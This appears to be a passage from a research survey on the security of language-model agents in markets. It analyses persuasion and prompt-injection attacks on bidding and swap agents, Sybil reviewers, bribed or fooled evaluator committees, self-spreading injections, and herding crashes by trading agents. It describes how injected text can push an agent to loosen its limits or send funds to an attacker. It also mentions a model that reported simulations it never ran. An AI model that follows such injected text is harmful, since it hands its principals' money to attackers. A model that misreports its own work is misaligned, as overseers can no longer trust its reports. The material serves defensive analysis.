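v_w ≥ b_w − δ ≥ b_h − δ ≥ v_h − 2δ

and the welfare loss is at most 2δ, however many bidders take part. To approach this limit, the attacker has to know the values and send each bidder a different message. A seller has little reason to bother. The misallocation raises its price from $91 to $95, while a common shift of $5 would have raised it to $96.

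### When one power makes another more valuable

The auction attack needs only words. Sun and colleagues don't work through an attack that combines words with control over transaction order, but the earlier sandwich attack can serve as an illustration. With a 1% slippage limit, the attacker earned 1.10 B. Suppose it can also send a message that persuades the agent to loosen the limit to one sixth, so that the agent accepts 75.76 A instead of 90.00 A. The attacker can now front-run with 100 B and earn 18.03 B. Counting only the profit from the sandwich, the four cases are:

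| Attacker's powers | Profit |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Transaction order only | 1.10 B |
| Message only | 0 |
| Both | 18.03 B |

The message earns nothing by itself, because the agent still receives 90.91 A if nobody trades ahead of it. If we add ordering power first, ordering contributes 1.10 B and the message contributes 16.93 B. If we add the message first, it contributes nothing and ordering contributes all 18.03 B. Sun and colleagues' sets always add ordering first, so they would credit the message with 16.93 B, but that figure depends on the order of addition as well as on the message's power.

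A defender can avoid the question of credit by calculating how much each defence would save. An honest private relay removes the ordering power and saves 18.03 B. Hard-coding the limit at 1% removes the message's effect and saves 16.93 B. Adding the two savings would count most of the loss twice.

The forum post contains a similar mistake. Its author first claimed that a protocol's extractable value is the sum of the value from seven independent channels. A reader objected that stopping ordering attacks on an exchange also seemed to reduce the activity of liquidation bots, which profit from the forced sale of borrowers' collateral. The author then proposed adding up the value of the underlying privileges instead, such as control over sequencing. The swap is a counterexample to that sum too, because control over order is worth 1.10 B alone and access to the agent's context is worth nothing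 alone, but together they are worth 18.03 B.

In other cases, the gains from two powers are additive. Suppose the seller in the three-bidder auction can read the bids and insert one of its own just below the highest. This alone raises the price from $95 to nearly $100. Combined with a common shift of $5, it raises the price to nearly $105. Each power adds about $5, whichever is applied first.

The nested sets also leave out some common attackers. A seller on a marketplace can write messages but usually can't control transaction order, and every set in the definition that includes messages also includes ordering. The three powers can be combined in eight ways, and the definition uses four. This makes no difference for a shop where transaction order doesn't matter, but for the swap, an analyst should compute the extractable value for every combination that a real attacker might hold.

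### A bidding rule that wording can't change

Sun and colleagues call an agent persuasion robust if messages with the same relevant facts always lead it to the same decision, or to the same odds if it randomises. They prove that a bidder has this property if its bid takes the form

bᵢ = fᵢ(vᵢ, τ)

under the following conditions:

- The rule fᵢ is deterministic, and the agent commits to it before the interaction.
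- The private value vᵢ is settled beforehand, independently of anything the attacker writes.
- The context τ is canonical, so every wording of the same facts produces the same record.
- The context is also attested, meaning that the agent can verify where the record came from and how software produced it.

The proof is that rewording a message changes neither vᵢ nor τ, so it can't change the bid. This fails without these conditions. If the agent hasn't committed to a rule, a message can persuade it to use a different one. If the seller's description influences vᵢ, praise can raise vᵢ and therefore the bid. And if "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" produce different records, the agent can still respond to the difference.

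The theorem doesn't guarantee that fᵢ is a good rule, since an agent that always bids half its value also meets the conditions. In the second-price auction, bidding vᵢ is at least as good as any other rule. If every agent bids this way, the outcome is the same as in the honest auction.

For the swap agent, a fixed 1% limit and reserves read directly from the ledger come close to meeting the conditions. The message then adds nothing to the attacker's extractable value, which returns to 1.10 B. But an attacker can still change the facts by moving the price before the agent asks for a quote.

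The headphone purchase is harder because the user wants the agent to work out what each pair is worth. She knows the $200 cap but not the value of a pair she has never seen. The agent can estimate that value from a standard record of weight, battery life, return rate and similar data, but the estimate ignores anything the record leaves out.

Suppose the user wears glasses. Half the pairs on sale for $150 fit comfortably over them and are worth $200 to her. The rest pinch and are worth $120. If the record has no field for this, the agent buys a pair worth $160 on average, and she gains $10. With a reliable description, the agent would buy a pair that fits, and she would gain $50. Discarding the prose would therefore cost her $40, more than the $33 or so that GPT-4o would overpay because of the keep-or-return wording.

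The marketplace could add a field for glasses, but the next user may care about something else. A seller could also lie in that field. The theorem doesn't cover lies, because a false entry changes the stated facts and not just the wording. Sun and colleagues accept that a usable interface has to keep information that matters to a decision and exclude irrelevant persuasion, and that someone has to test this on the actual model and interface. They also point out that signed payment authorisations don't solve the problem, because a signature can prove that an agent agreed to pay $170, but the persuasion happened before it signed.

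### How large is δ?

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the bound δ and the set of shifts an attacker can reach are modelling assumptions. They don't estimate δ for any model or GEV for any market.

Auction experiments cast doubt on the assumption that models bid truthfully before any attack, at least for some models. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran second-price auctions with no attacker, three bidders and values from $0 to $49. Bids averaged $0.50 below value for Claude 3.5 Haiku, $1.60 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, $3.30 for GPT-4o and $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B. The most common plan was to bid slightly below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bids.

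Some bids differed from the value by $10 to $20. The welfare proof applies to errors from any source, so for errors of up to $20 it guarantees only that the loss is at most $40. That guarantee is almost useless in an auction where nothing is worth more than $49.

Zhu and colleagues also changed the explanatory text while keeping the rules and values the same. Across the four models, the average absolute error was $3.20 with the standard text. It fell to $1.95 with an explanation that a bid decides whether you win and not what you pay, and to $1.29 with a description of the possible outcomes. It rose to $4.71 with an instruction to be risk-averse. These results are only suggestive, because none of the three effects was significant in a stricter check that accounted for having only four models. They also can't be used to set an upper limit on δ, because the researchers weren't looking for the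 most damaging text.

The improvements are a problem for the definition of persuasion robustness. The sentence about winning and paying follows from the rules, so it arguably adds no fact. If so, a bidder that plays better after reading it fails the robustness test. We could instead count the sentence as a relevant fact, but then the result depends on how the analyst chooses φ.

More capable models may start closer to the truthful benchmark. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, found that GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly as theory recommends in the private-value auctions where they could observe its bidding. This suggests that the model starts close to the benchmark, but doesn't show how far hostile text could move it.

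An agent's stated reasons may not reveal a shift either. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, agents made fewer errors because of the sentence about winning and paying, but none of the 600 plans they wrote after reading it repeated the point.

Buecheler and colleagues measured premiums for individual sentences. These are closer to what we need because they are in money, but the researchers describe them as price equivalents for a particular prompt, not as willingness to pay. They cite evidence that changing a price can also change what a model assumes about details the prompt leaves out. Also, each premium applies to only one sentence, while δ has to cover every sentence an attacker could write.

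Testing more sentences can only raise the lower bound on δ. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 messages at random from some source, and none moves a bid by more than $8. The tester can then be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a thousand messages from that source would move a bid by more than $8. This gives little assurance against an attacker who searches for such a message instead of drawing at random.

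### Upper limits without a list of texts

GEV has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because Σ_msg and Σ_ctx also include lies and injected commands. A successful attack proves only that GEV is at least as large as the attack's gain over the baseline. Language could add more than the 18.03 B in the sandwich example. A message that persuaded the agent to drop its slippage limit would let the attacker take almost all of the 100 B, and a message that persuaded the agent to send the tokens to the attacker's address would let the attacker take them without any ordering power.

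A principal can use limits in ordinary code to calculate an upper bound on GEV without listing the possible texts or knowing anything about the language model. Suppose the code allows a single swap of 100 B on this exchange and lets the model choose any slippage limit up to one sixth. The agent pays $10,000 and receives at least $7,576 worth of A, so by the earlier argument nobody can extract more than $2,424. An honest trader could already earn $909 by rebalancing afterwards. GEV is therefore at most $1,515, whatever anyone writes, and it reaches that figure if some message persuades the agent to use the loosest limit. Reducing the code's maximum slippage limit to 1% lowers the bound to $91.

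### Gains, costs and losses

GEV is a poor predictor of attacks because it leaves out the cost of acquiring power. If a relay operator charged $2,000 to place trades around a swap, a searcher wouldn't pay that to earn 18.03 B, or $1,803. GEV is still useful for comparing designs, because prices for access change and the relay operator already has the power without paying anyone.

GEV also excludes damage that doesn't enrich the attacker. An outsider who made the wrong agent win the two-bidder auction would destroy $9 of value and gain nothing, so the outsider's GEV would be zero, as would the saboteur's in the headphone example. A defender who cares about such attacks needs a separate bound on losses, like the 2δ limit for the auction.

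Finally, holding everyone else's strategies fixed rules out any response from the victims. Principals who learned that sellers' texts raise bids by $5 could tell their agents to subtract $5, which would restore truthful bids as long as the sellers kept using those texts. If the sellers went back to plain descriptions, the same agents would bid $5 too little.

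## Attacks on groups of agents: false identities, bribes, shared errors and spread

Limits in code protect one agent at a time, but markets also depend on groups. Buyers vouch for a seller through reviews, evaluators vote on whether work deserves payment, and traders set a price through their orders. A group is more reliable than one member only if its members are separate parties who don't all make the same mistake.

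### One party with many names

Opening an account on an agent marketplace usually costs little, so one party can create many Sybil identities that appear to be separate users. Agoragentic, a marketplace operator, describes a seller that bought its own services through 30 puppet accounts. The accounts made 6,039 calls in under four hours, all to that seller's listings, which made the listings look popular and reliable. The operator's main evidence is how quickly the accounts were registered, with one batch of eight appearing within 34 seconds, so a seller who registered accounts more slowly would have been harder to detect.

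A public registry can prove which key left a review without proving that the reviewer bought anything. Sun and colleagues examined feedback on the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum under ERC-8004, a draft standard for agent identity and reputation. They matched 980 feedback records to ledger events, 645 of which came from a single issuer. That issuer may be an honest monitoring service, but the records give little evidence either way. The researchers could parse the contents of 219 records. None of these named a task in the fields they searched, and only two could be traced to a confirmed payment.

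False names can also change prices. They don't help a buyer in a second-price auction for one item, because an extra bid can only raise the price, but they sometimes help when several items are for sale. Suppose a seller auctions two speakers. An honest buyer values the pair at $100 and a single speaker at nothing, while the attacker values each speaker at $30. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which extends the second-price rule to several items, picks the allocation with the highest total bids and charges each winner what its presence costs the other bidders.

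| Attacker's bids | Who gets the speakers | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| $30 for each, under one name | The honest buyer | $60 |
| $100 for each, under two names | The attacker | $0 |

In the second row, if one of the false names were absent, the remaining bidders could get at most $100 of value, either by giving the pair to the honest buyer or by giving one speaker to the other false name. With both names present, the other name still gets $100 of value. Neither name appears to reduce what the other bidders get, so neither pays. The attacker gets a pair worth $60 to it for free, and the seller loses $60. The trick is risky, because if a third buyer had bid $80 for either speaker, each false name would have paid $80.

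VCG resists false names under a condition that roughly rules out items worth more together than apart. The speakers violate this condition. Sun and colleagues also point to an alternative, the Leveled Division Set auction, which resists false names when the way of dividing the items and the reserve prices are fixed. Both guarantees cover one party using several names, but not separate parties who collude.

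When a group votes, a designer can weight votes by the money each voter has at stake. Kleros, a system that resolves disputes with juries, selects jurors in proportion to their stake. An attacker therefore can't raise their total chance of selection by splitting a fixed stake among a hundred names, though a rich attacker can still buy more stake.

### What a false verdict costs

Suppose the headphone user's agent hires another agent to compare fifty pairs and write a report. A contract holds the payment in escrow until an evaluator approves the report. Mao and colleagues describe this arrangement in the Agent Commerce Protocol and in ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard based on experience with the protocol. An evaluator lets agents trade work that no program can check, but a provider who corrupts the evaluator gets paid for bad work.

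The evaluator's discretion is unnecessary if a program can check the work, though no program can do so for the headphone report. Sun and colleagues ran scripted cases on the ERC-8183 escrow where the job was to hash a document. An evaluator free to answer as it liked released payment for all 12 wrong results and blocked payment for 8 of the 16 right ones. With a contract that recomputed the hash and that the provider could call directly, the escrow paid for all 16 right results and none of the wrong ones.

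A single evaluator with no deposit will approve a bad report for any bribe larger than the future income it risks. A newly created identity has almost no future income to lose, so the bribe can be tiny even if the escrow holds $10,000.

Bonds raise the price. Suppose the system draws a committee from evaluators who have each deposited a bond b for this job, and payment requires t approvals. Let q now be the probability that an evaluator who approves bad work loses its bond. Each false vote then costs qb on average. A bribed evaluator will demand at least that much, and an attacker who owns the seat bears the loss itself. Since the attacker needs at least t false votes whenever it succeeds,

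expected cost ≥ t · q · b · P(success)

With t = 5, q = 0.5 and b = $100, each successful attack costs at least 5 × 0.5 × 100 = $250 on average, so a provider who stands to gain less than $250 has no reason to bribe. If the provider could gain $1,000, the bonds would have to be above $400 to deter bribery.

The bound's weak point is q, because each false approval must risk the penalty whether or not the attack succeeds. Some voting schemes punish whoever disagrees with the majority, so bribed evaluators lose nothing if the attack succeeds, because they are then in the majority. For subjective work, there may be no evidence that an evaluator lied, in which case q is close to zero and the size of the bond hardly matters.

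Larger bonds also increase the losses honest evaluators can expect from mistakes. An evaluator who mistakenly approves a bad report in 4% of jobs loses an average of 0.04 × 0.5 × $100 = $2 per job with a $100 bond, or $8 with a $400 bond, and will refuse jobs that pay less than this loss. If only false approvals carry a penalty, the safest policy for an evaluator is to reject anything doubtful.

An attacker can avoid the bonds by making honest evaluators err. Suppose a provider spends $20 on trials to produce a bad report that has a 40% chance of fooling the committee, so each success costs $50 on average. Raising the bonds from $100 to $10,000 increases the cost of bribery from $250 to $25,000, but fooling the evaluators still costs $50 because they pay any penalties. Bonds would help against this attack only if they led evaluators to check more carefully. Sun and colleagues prove that the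 cheapest attack using a single method never costs more than the cheapest way of inducing mistakes. Combined attacks need a separate analysis, since a provider might fool three evaluators and bribe two.

### How many independent votes a committee has

The usual protection against honest mistakes is a larger committee. How much it helps depends on whether the members make the same mistakes.

Let Xᵢ equal 1 if evaluator i errs and 0 otherwise. Each evaluator errs with probability e, so Xᵢ has variance e(1 − e). If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, each pair has covariance ρe(1 − e). The fraction of the n evaluators who err then has variance

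σ² = [n · e(1 − e) + n(n − 1) · ρe(1 − e)] / n² = e(1 − e) / n_eff

where

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the number of independent evaluators whose average would vary as much as the group's. With nine evaluators and ρ = 0.3, it is 9 / 3.4 = 2.65. Adding members cannot raise it above 1/ρ, or about 3.3. The correlation may be higher in practice. Wang and Saxena cite a measurement in which ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. If that figure was calculated the same way, the correlation was about 0.68.

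Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far above its mean, turns the variance into a bound on wrong majorities:

P(majority wrong) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (½ − e)²)

For nine evaluators who each err 20% of the time, the bound is 0.17 if their errors are independent and 0.40 if the correlation is 0.3. These are ceilings rather than predictions. The actual rate depends on how the errors coincide:

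| Nine evaluators, each wrong 20% of the time | Majority wrong |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 2% |
| Correlation 0.3: in 30% of jobs, all nine rely on one shared source that is wrong a fifth of the time | 7% |
| Correlation 0.3: exactly five err in 32% of jobs, one in 22% and none in the rest | 32% |

The last two committees have the same error rate e and the same pairwise correlation ρ, but the first of the two does better than a single evaluator and the second does worse. An operator who measures only e and ρ can't tell which committee they have, so they need to count how often a majority of the evaluators fail together.

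Both e and ρ must be measured on the kind of bad work an attacker would submit, not on ordinary work. A provider who tests reports on a copy of the evaluators' model is searching for cases in which all the evaluators fail. Once e exceeds one half, the bound no longer applies, and adding independent evaluators makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

### A committee judges 120 answers

Sun and colleagues tested this with 120 existing answers to users' requests. People had already scored each answer for helpfulness from zero to four, with 24 answers at each score. The researchers treated the 48 answers that scored three or four as good enough to pay for and the other 72 as below the reference. Fourteen language models then scored the answers without seeing the human scores.

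The strictest two-model committee in the main comparison paired Qwen3.5 9B with Gemma 4 E4B, both small models that run on local hardware. Qwen alone approved 19 of the 72 below-reference answers. Adding Gemma barely helped, since it rejected none of those 19. Requiring both models to approve cut the number to 17 only because Gemma returned no usable vote on the other two.

Adding a third small model, Ministral 3 3B, had opposite effects under the two voting rules:

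| Committee | Below-reference answers approved, of 72 |
|---|---|
| Qwen and Gemma, both must approve | 17 |
| With Ministral, all three must approve | 13 |
| With Ministral, two of three must approve | 34 |

The 17 extra approvals under majority vote were answers that Ministral and only one of the other two models approved. Qwen, the strictest model, had approved only 19 bad answers in all, so the two more lenient models must have outvoted it on at least 15 of the 17.

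Larger committees didn't fix this. Across all possible majority committees drawn from eight local models, the median number of bad approvals stayed between 44 and 45, whether the committee had one, three, five or seven members. Five of the eight models individually approved more than half of the bad answers, so they didn't meet the condition e < ½.

Requiring unanimity left more good answers unpaid and more decisions pending because a model gave no usable vote. It also makes payments easier to block. With nine evaluators, a provider who wants a false approval must corrupt all nine, but a dishonest client needs only one to reject the work or stay silent, and ERC-8183 refunds the client when the job expires.

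No attacker took part in this experiment, and the committees consisted of small models. Larger models struck a different balance between approving bad answers and withholding approval from good ones. Qwen3.6 Plus, for example, approved 16 of the 72 bad answers but withheld approval from 25 of the 48 good ones. The human scores are also an imperfect standard, especially near the cutoff. Still, the result shows designers that adding an evaluator can double the number of bad payments when nobody has tested how its votes combine with the others.

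### Injections that copy themselves

A shared mistake affects every evaluator at once, whereas an injection can also spread from agent to agent if the planted text makes an agent repeat it in its own messages. Wang and Saxena cite demonstrations in which such prompts spread among email assistants and through multi-agent systems.

The standard model of an infection's early stage is a branching process. Each infected agent's messages reach k others, and each reader becomes infected and passes the text on with probability p. One infected agent therefore causes R = kp new infections on average. The expected number of infected agents in successive generations is 1, R, R², and so on. If R is below one, the expected total is 1 / (1 − R). If R is above one, the infection may still die out by chance, but otherwise it grows until few new readers remain.

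With ten readers per agent and p = 5%, R is 0.5 and an outbreak infects two agents on average, including the first. With p = 20%, R is 2. The probability z that an infection starting from one agent dies out then satisfies z = (0.8 + 0.2z)¹⁰, because each of the ten readers must either resist the text or start a chain that dies out. The solution is about 0.16, so a large outbreak follows about 84% of the time.

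Wang and Saxena calculate from published injection rates that a channel with ten readers is enough to pass the threshold, even for the most resistant frontier model in one benchmark. This suggests that the margin of safety is small, but it doesn't measure an actual outbreak, because getting an agent to obey a planted command is easier than getting it to also copy the command faithfully to others. With ten readers, the 13% click rate that Korgul and colleagues measured for GPT-5 would give R = 1.3 if every click led to a copy, but not every click would.

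Memory can raise a weak injection above the threshold of R = 1. If p is 2% and each message reaches ten readers, R is 0.2. But if the agent stores the text and sends it in six sessions, each time to ten new readers, R rises to 1.2.

The model treats infections as independent, which is doubtful when the agents share a language model, as the four payment agents did earlier. If each text works on every agent or on none, a p of 13% still gives an average R of 1.3, but 87% of texts never spread and the rest infect every agent they reach. The operator should calculate R for the most effective text it can find, because an attacker will release only a text that works.

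An operator can lower R by making agents harder to inject or by reducing the number of agents that read each message. Cutting that number from ten to four raises the threshold value of p from 10% to 25%, but it also makes it harder for an honest agent to warn the others.

### When many agents sell

Traders can affect one another without communicating, because they all react to the same price. Suppose N agents each sell s shares for every dollar the price falls, and each share sold lowers the price by λ dollars. A $1 fall then causes a further fall of g = Nsλ dollars, which causes another of g², and so on. If g is below one, an initial fall of d grows to a total of d / (1 − g). With s = 10 and λ = $0.0001, 400 agents give a g of 0.4 and a total fall about 1.67 times the initial one. With 800 agents, g is 0.8 and the total is five times the initial fall. With 1,000 agents, g reaches one and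 the formula sets no limit on the fall, though in a real market other traders would buy or the agents would run out of shares to sell.

Agents can also crash a market without this loop, by reacting to the same news at the same time. Wang and Saxena simulated both cases using the decisions of real language models. They first extended their fake-headline test of three models to other situations and recorded how often each model bought, sold or held 300 shares. They then let hundreds of agents with those tendencies trade one stock for an hour. The stock was always worth $100, and simulated value traders bought below that price and sold above it. Each agent decided once every four minutes, the time one widely used trading design takes to reach a decision.

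The table shows the average largest fall with 400 agents. The first shock is a fake report of a fraud investigation, and the second is a sale of 120,000 shares by someone else. The third is a much faster sale that causes a crash about as deep as the one in US markets in May 2010.

| Shock | No agents | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Any of the three, with two controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
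| Fake headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| Large sale | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| Outside crash | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% |

Luna did not trade on price changes alone, so its agents did not worsen either price shock. But after the headline, most of them sold everything within one four-minute cycle, which crashed the market. DeepSeek sold into falling prices once its position was losing money, which produced the feedback loop. An attacker who bet on a fall before publishing the headline would have profited without compromising any agent.

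Mixing the three models helped with feedback, reducing the outside crash from 17.3% to 12.8%, because Luna didn't add to it. It barely helped with the headline, where 200 mixed agents still crashed the market in 92% of runs because all three models sell on bad news. Using different models therefore protects a group only against shocks that the models respond to differently.

The first of the two controls freezes all new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, and the second stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. Both run in ordinary code, outside the model. The second works only because it halts the agent without selling its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with a stop-loss order, which sells at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their thresholds, so a stop-loss that is sensible for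 one investor is disastrous when hundreds use the same one. The controls have a drawback in quiet markets, where the freeze halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times an hour and Gemini agents 2.4 times.

The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not trigger in any of 300 headline runs. The rule compares the price with its average over the last five minutes, and the agents' orders arrived slowly enough for that average to fall with the price.

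#### From a simulation to a real crash

This study measured the models' decisions but assumed how the market behaves. When agents decided at their own intervals of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, although 600 did so in 97%. Crashing a deeper market also takes proportionally more agents. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash every time. That number of agents is about 1% of the agentic accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but they would all have to hold the same stock and react to the same headline. The simulation shows that the models' behaviour could produce a crash under these conditions, but not how likely the conditions are.

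Official warnings provide less evidence because they concern what might happen. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown, and that Democrats on a US House committee sent the US securities regulator 13 questions about herding by such agents. The 2010 crash is an actual case, but it involved conventional trading programs. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) argues that the risk to the financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how similar the agents are and how tightly their decisions connect to execution. The simulation supports that argument, but Gong's own model is theoretical, and he describes the accompanying data analysis as exploratory.

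### A marketplace under sabotage

Some groups can protect themselves by changing the rules of trade. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared seven such changes in a simulated marketplace. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gained 3 for each unit they consumed of the other two. They could therefore gain only by bartering, and either side could cheat by taking the goods and delivering nothing. Each agent was told to maximise its own gains.

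The agents played 200 rounds under each set of rules. Four saboteurs that always cheated joined after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150, bringing the total to 16 of the 34 agents. The table gives the average honest agent's total gain and the change in its gain between the first 50 rounds and the last 50.

| Rules | How they work | Total gain | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
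| Mediation | If both sides delegate a trade, a neutral program exchanges the goods | 1,556 | +13% |
| Network rewiring | Agents drop trading partners and request new ones | 1,352 | −1% |
| Governance | A program monitors agents, then warns, fines and suspends them | 1,288 | 0% |
| Communication only | Agents can talk but have no formal protection | 1,209 | −11% |
| Contracts | Signed terms with a penalty for breach | 1,130 | +6% |
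| Public reputation | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 1,105 | −10% |
| Complaints | Victims pay a fee to have a case judged | 852 | −8% |
| Costly sanctions | An agent pays 1 to take 3 from another | 685 | −15% |

Mediation came first by a wide margin, and Ng and Shen conclude that preventing cheating works better than punishing it. But the two columns measure different things. Before any saboteur arrived, agents under sanctions were already gaining only about half as much as agents with a mediator, so much of the ranking reflects how far the rules reduce gains even without an attack. Contracts, for example, held up well under attack but led to only 2,717 trades, against 12,563 with communication alone. The market also survived without formal protection. When nearly half the agents were saboteurs, honest agents who could only talk to one another lost just 11%.

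Average gains don't show how equally the agents shared them. Honest agents gained 17% less on average under governance than under mediation, but their gains were much more equal, with a Gini coefficient (0 means everyone gains the same) of 0.07 against 0.22. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) instead proposes a single score for comparing models in simulated markets, which combines stability, integrity, welfare and profitability. A single score is convenient, but its weights would determine how much equality counts relative to higher average gains.

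Ng and Shen then replaced the scripted saboteurs with ones that used a language model to write their messages, and improved the attack over six versions. Honest agents could dismiss false claims about trades by checking the public record, but the record didn't include motives. In the sixth version, saboteurs cited a real trade from the record and added a motive that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. This version reduced honest agents' gains under mediation by 13%. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5%, from 1,912 to 1,367.

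The study describes mediation as bent but not broken, since honest agents' gains stayed positive. This is only limited evidence of robustness, because the study defines robustness by comparison with an unprotected market under the same attack, and Ng and Shen ran the improved attacks only against mediation. They also ran each condition only once. The first version of the attack raised honest agents' gains by 14%, which they attribute to the extra trading it brought. But chance differences between runs could be as large as the 13% loss from the sixth version, so both that loss and the order of the closer results in the table are uncertain.

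The mediator is also safer than any that a real market could hire. It is part of the simulation's code, so no one can bribe or mislead it, and it only moves units of identical goods. If agents asked it to exchange $50 for a report on headphones, it would have to judge whether the report was worth paying for, and the provider could attack the mediator in the same ways as any other evaluator.

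## Do language-model agents behave as the models assume?

The game-theoretic methods so far treat an agent as a player who has consistent preferences, updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, responds well to other players and can randomise. Attacks that begin by observing the agent also need its strategy to stay the same until the attack. An injected command can break these assumptions by replacing the agent's goal, but the assumptions may also fail without any tampering.

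Hadfield and Koh set out the case that agents fit economic models well. Developers build AI systems to achieve objectives using the actions and information available, which is also how economists describe a rational agent. Language models have also learned from economics textbooks, and in some experiments they appear to maximise expected utility, meaning they pick the option with the highest average value to them.

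Hadfield and Koh nevertheless resist the conclusion. Other experiments cast doubt on whether models' preferences are stable, and results for one generation of models may not hold for the next. Small differences from human behaviour can grow when many agents interact. We can also know that an agent optimises without knowing what it optimises. Their example is a model that, after researchers fine-tuned it to write insecure code, also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin. In a September 2025 version of the chapter, they added that few studies had examined how models update their beliefs. Newer work has tested belief updating and the other assumptions, with very different results for each.

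### Consistent preferences

Every game in the earlier sections gives each player a payoff, which makes sense only if the player's choices don't contradict one another. Suppose an agent buys one basket of goods when it could have afforded another. Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), it shouldn't buy the second basket when the first would have cost less, and the rule extends to longer chains of choices. The critical cost efficiency index measures how far we would have to shrink the agent's budgets to remove every contradiction. A score of 1 means that some utility function fits all the choices, as *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

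*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an early test in which GPT-3.5's choices about risk, time, food and sharing had an average consistency score above 0.997, higher than people's in comparable experiments. The test used only two goods and a limited number of budgets. Another study the paper cites found that giving models personas such as "economist" made their choices substantially less consistent. Even a perfect score of 1 doesn't show that an agent serves its principal, because an agent that always spends its whole budget on tea would get that score even if its principal doesn't want tea.

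Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investment portfolios described by their average return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. All 12 consistently avoided portfolios with both a lower return and a higher risk than the alternative. Their preferences also rarely formed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader could exploit such a cycle by charging the agent a small fee for each swap until it held its original portfolio again. On an index where 1 means no cycles, eleven models scored at least 0.957 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.857.

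The language models did much worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a plainly worse third portfolio not change the relative odds of choosing the original two. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 would mean no change. A headphone seller could try to exploit this by adding a decoy, such as the same pair at a higher price. Buchanan and Foster point out that such shifts alter the final choice only when the agent is nearly indifferent. Near-indifference may be common in a shop full of similar headphones, but a user who is also nearly indifferent loses little, and the rival seller bears most of the harm.

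The choice model that Allouah and colleagues fitted earlier to shopping agents also assumes this independence. Given the failure, their estimate that a badge is worth a 92% price increase may not hold on a page with different products.

All 12 models were averse to risk, but to different degrees. According to the fitted formulas, Qwen 3 8B would swap a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation for one with a 10% standard deviation only if the safer one returned at least 7.4%. Ministral 3 8B would make the swap for a return of 2%. A principal who replaces one model with the other therefore changes the agent's preferences without editing its instructions. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B toward a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched that target. Such fine-tuning could give the principal more control, at least over preferences simple enough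 to write as a formula.

### Coherent beliefs

If an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that a product will sell out and a 50% chance that it won't, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the product sells out and 50 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't. Buying both bets costs $1.10 and returns $1 either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss at the agent's own odds is called a Dutch book, and one exists whenever the agent's probabilities break the basic rules of probability.

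Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books (sets of bets that guarantee a loss) in 30 sets of forecasting questions. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half the sets allowed a Dutch book when they asked related questions in separate chats. Within a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. An agent that prices each bet in a new session is therefore exposed to Dutch books, but ordinary code can protect it by checking that the prices are consistent before posting them.

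A model with coherent probabilities can still update them wrongly when it sees new evidence. To test this, Filbry and colleagues invented proteins and asked models to identify which of eight classes a sample belonged to, using up to six experiments. The prompt gave the exact odds of each result. Without reasoning, every model ended up giving the right class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program did. With reasoning, the updates were almost exact, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the program. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it hadn't run. Once it could execute code, it ran them and matched the program.

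This shows that current models can do the arithmetic, but not that the limits on persuasion will hold for a shopping agent. Those limits also require the agent to know how sellers choose their messages. Filbry and colleagues supplied the equivalent information in the prompt, but a marketplace doesn't publish the share of reviews that are fake. Even accurate information may not be enough, since Lee and Park's pricing agents had the exact demand formula and still reacted to one gloomy sentence.

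Updating can also get worse over a long interaction. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open models play repeated games against an opponent of unknown type. They trained simple classifiers to read the models' beliefs about the opponent from their internal activations. They calculated the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) defines as the correlation between a model's updates and those Bayes' rule requires. By the tenth round of the simplest games, the coefficient had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the updates had become too small. A seller could exploit this by dealing honestly at first and cheating later, when the agent reacts less. However, the models had to answer without reasoning, and Filbry and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning would help.

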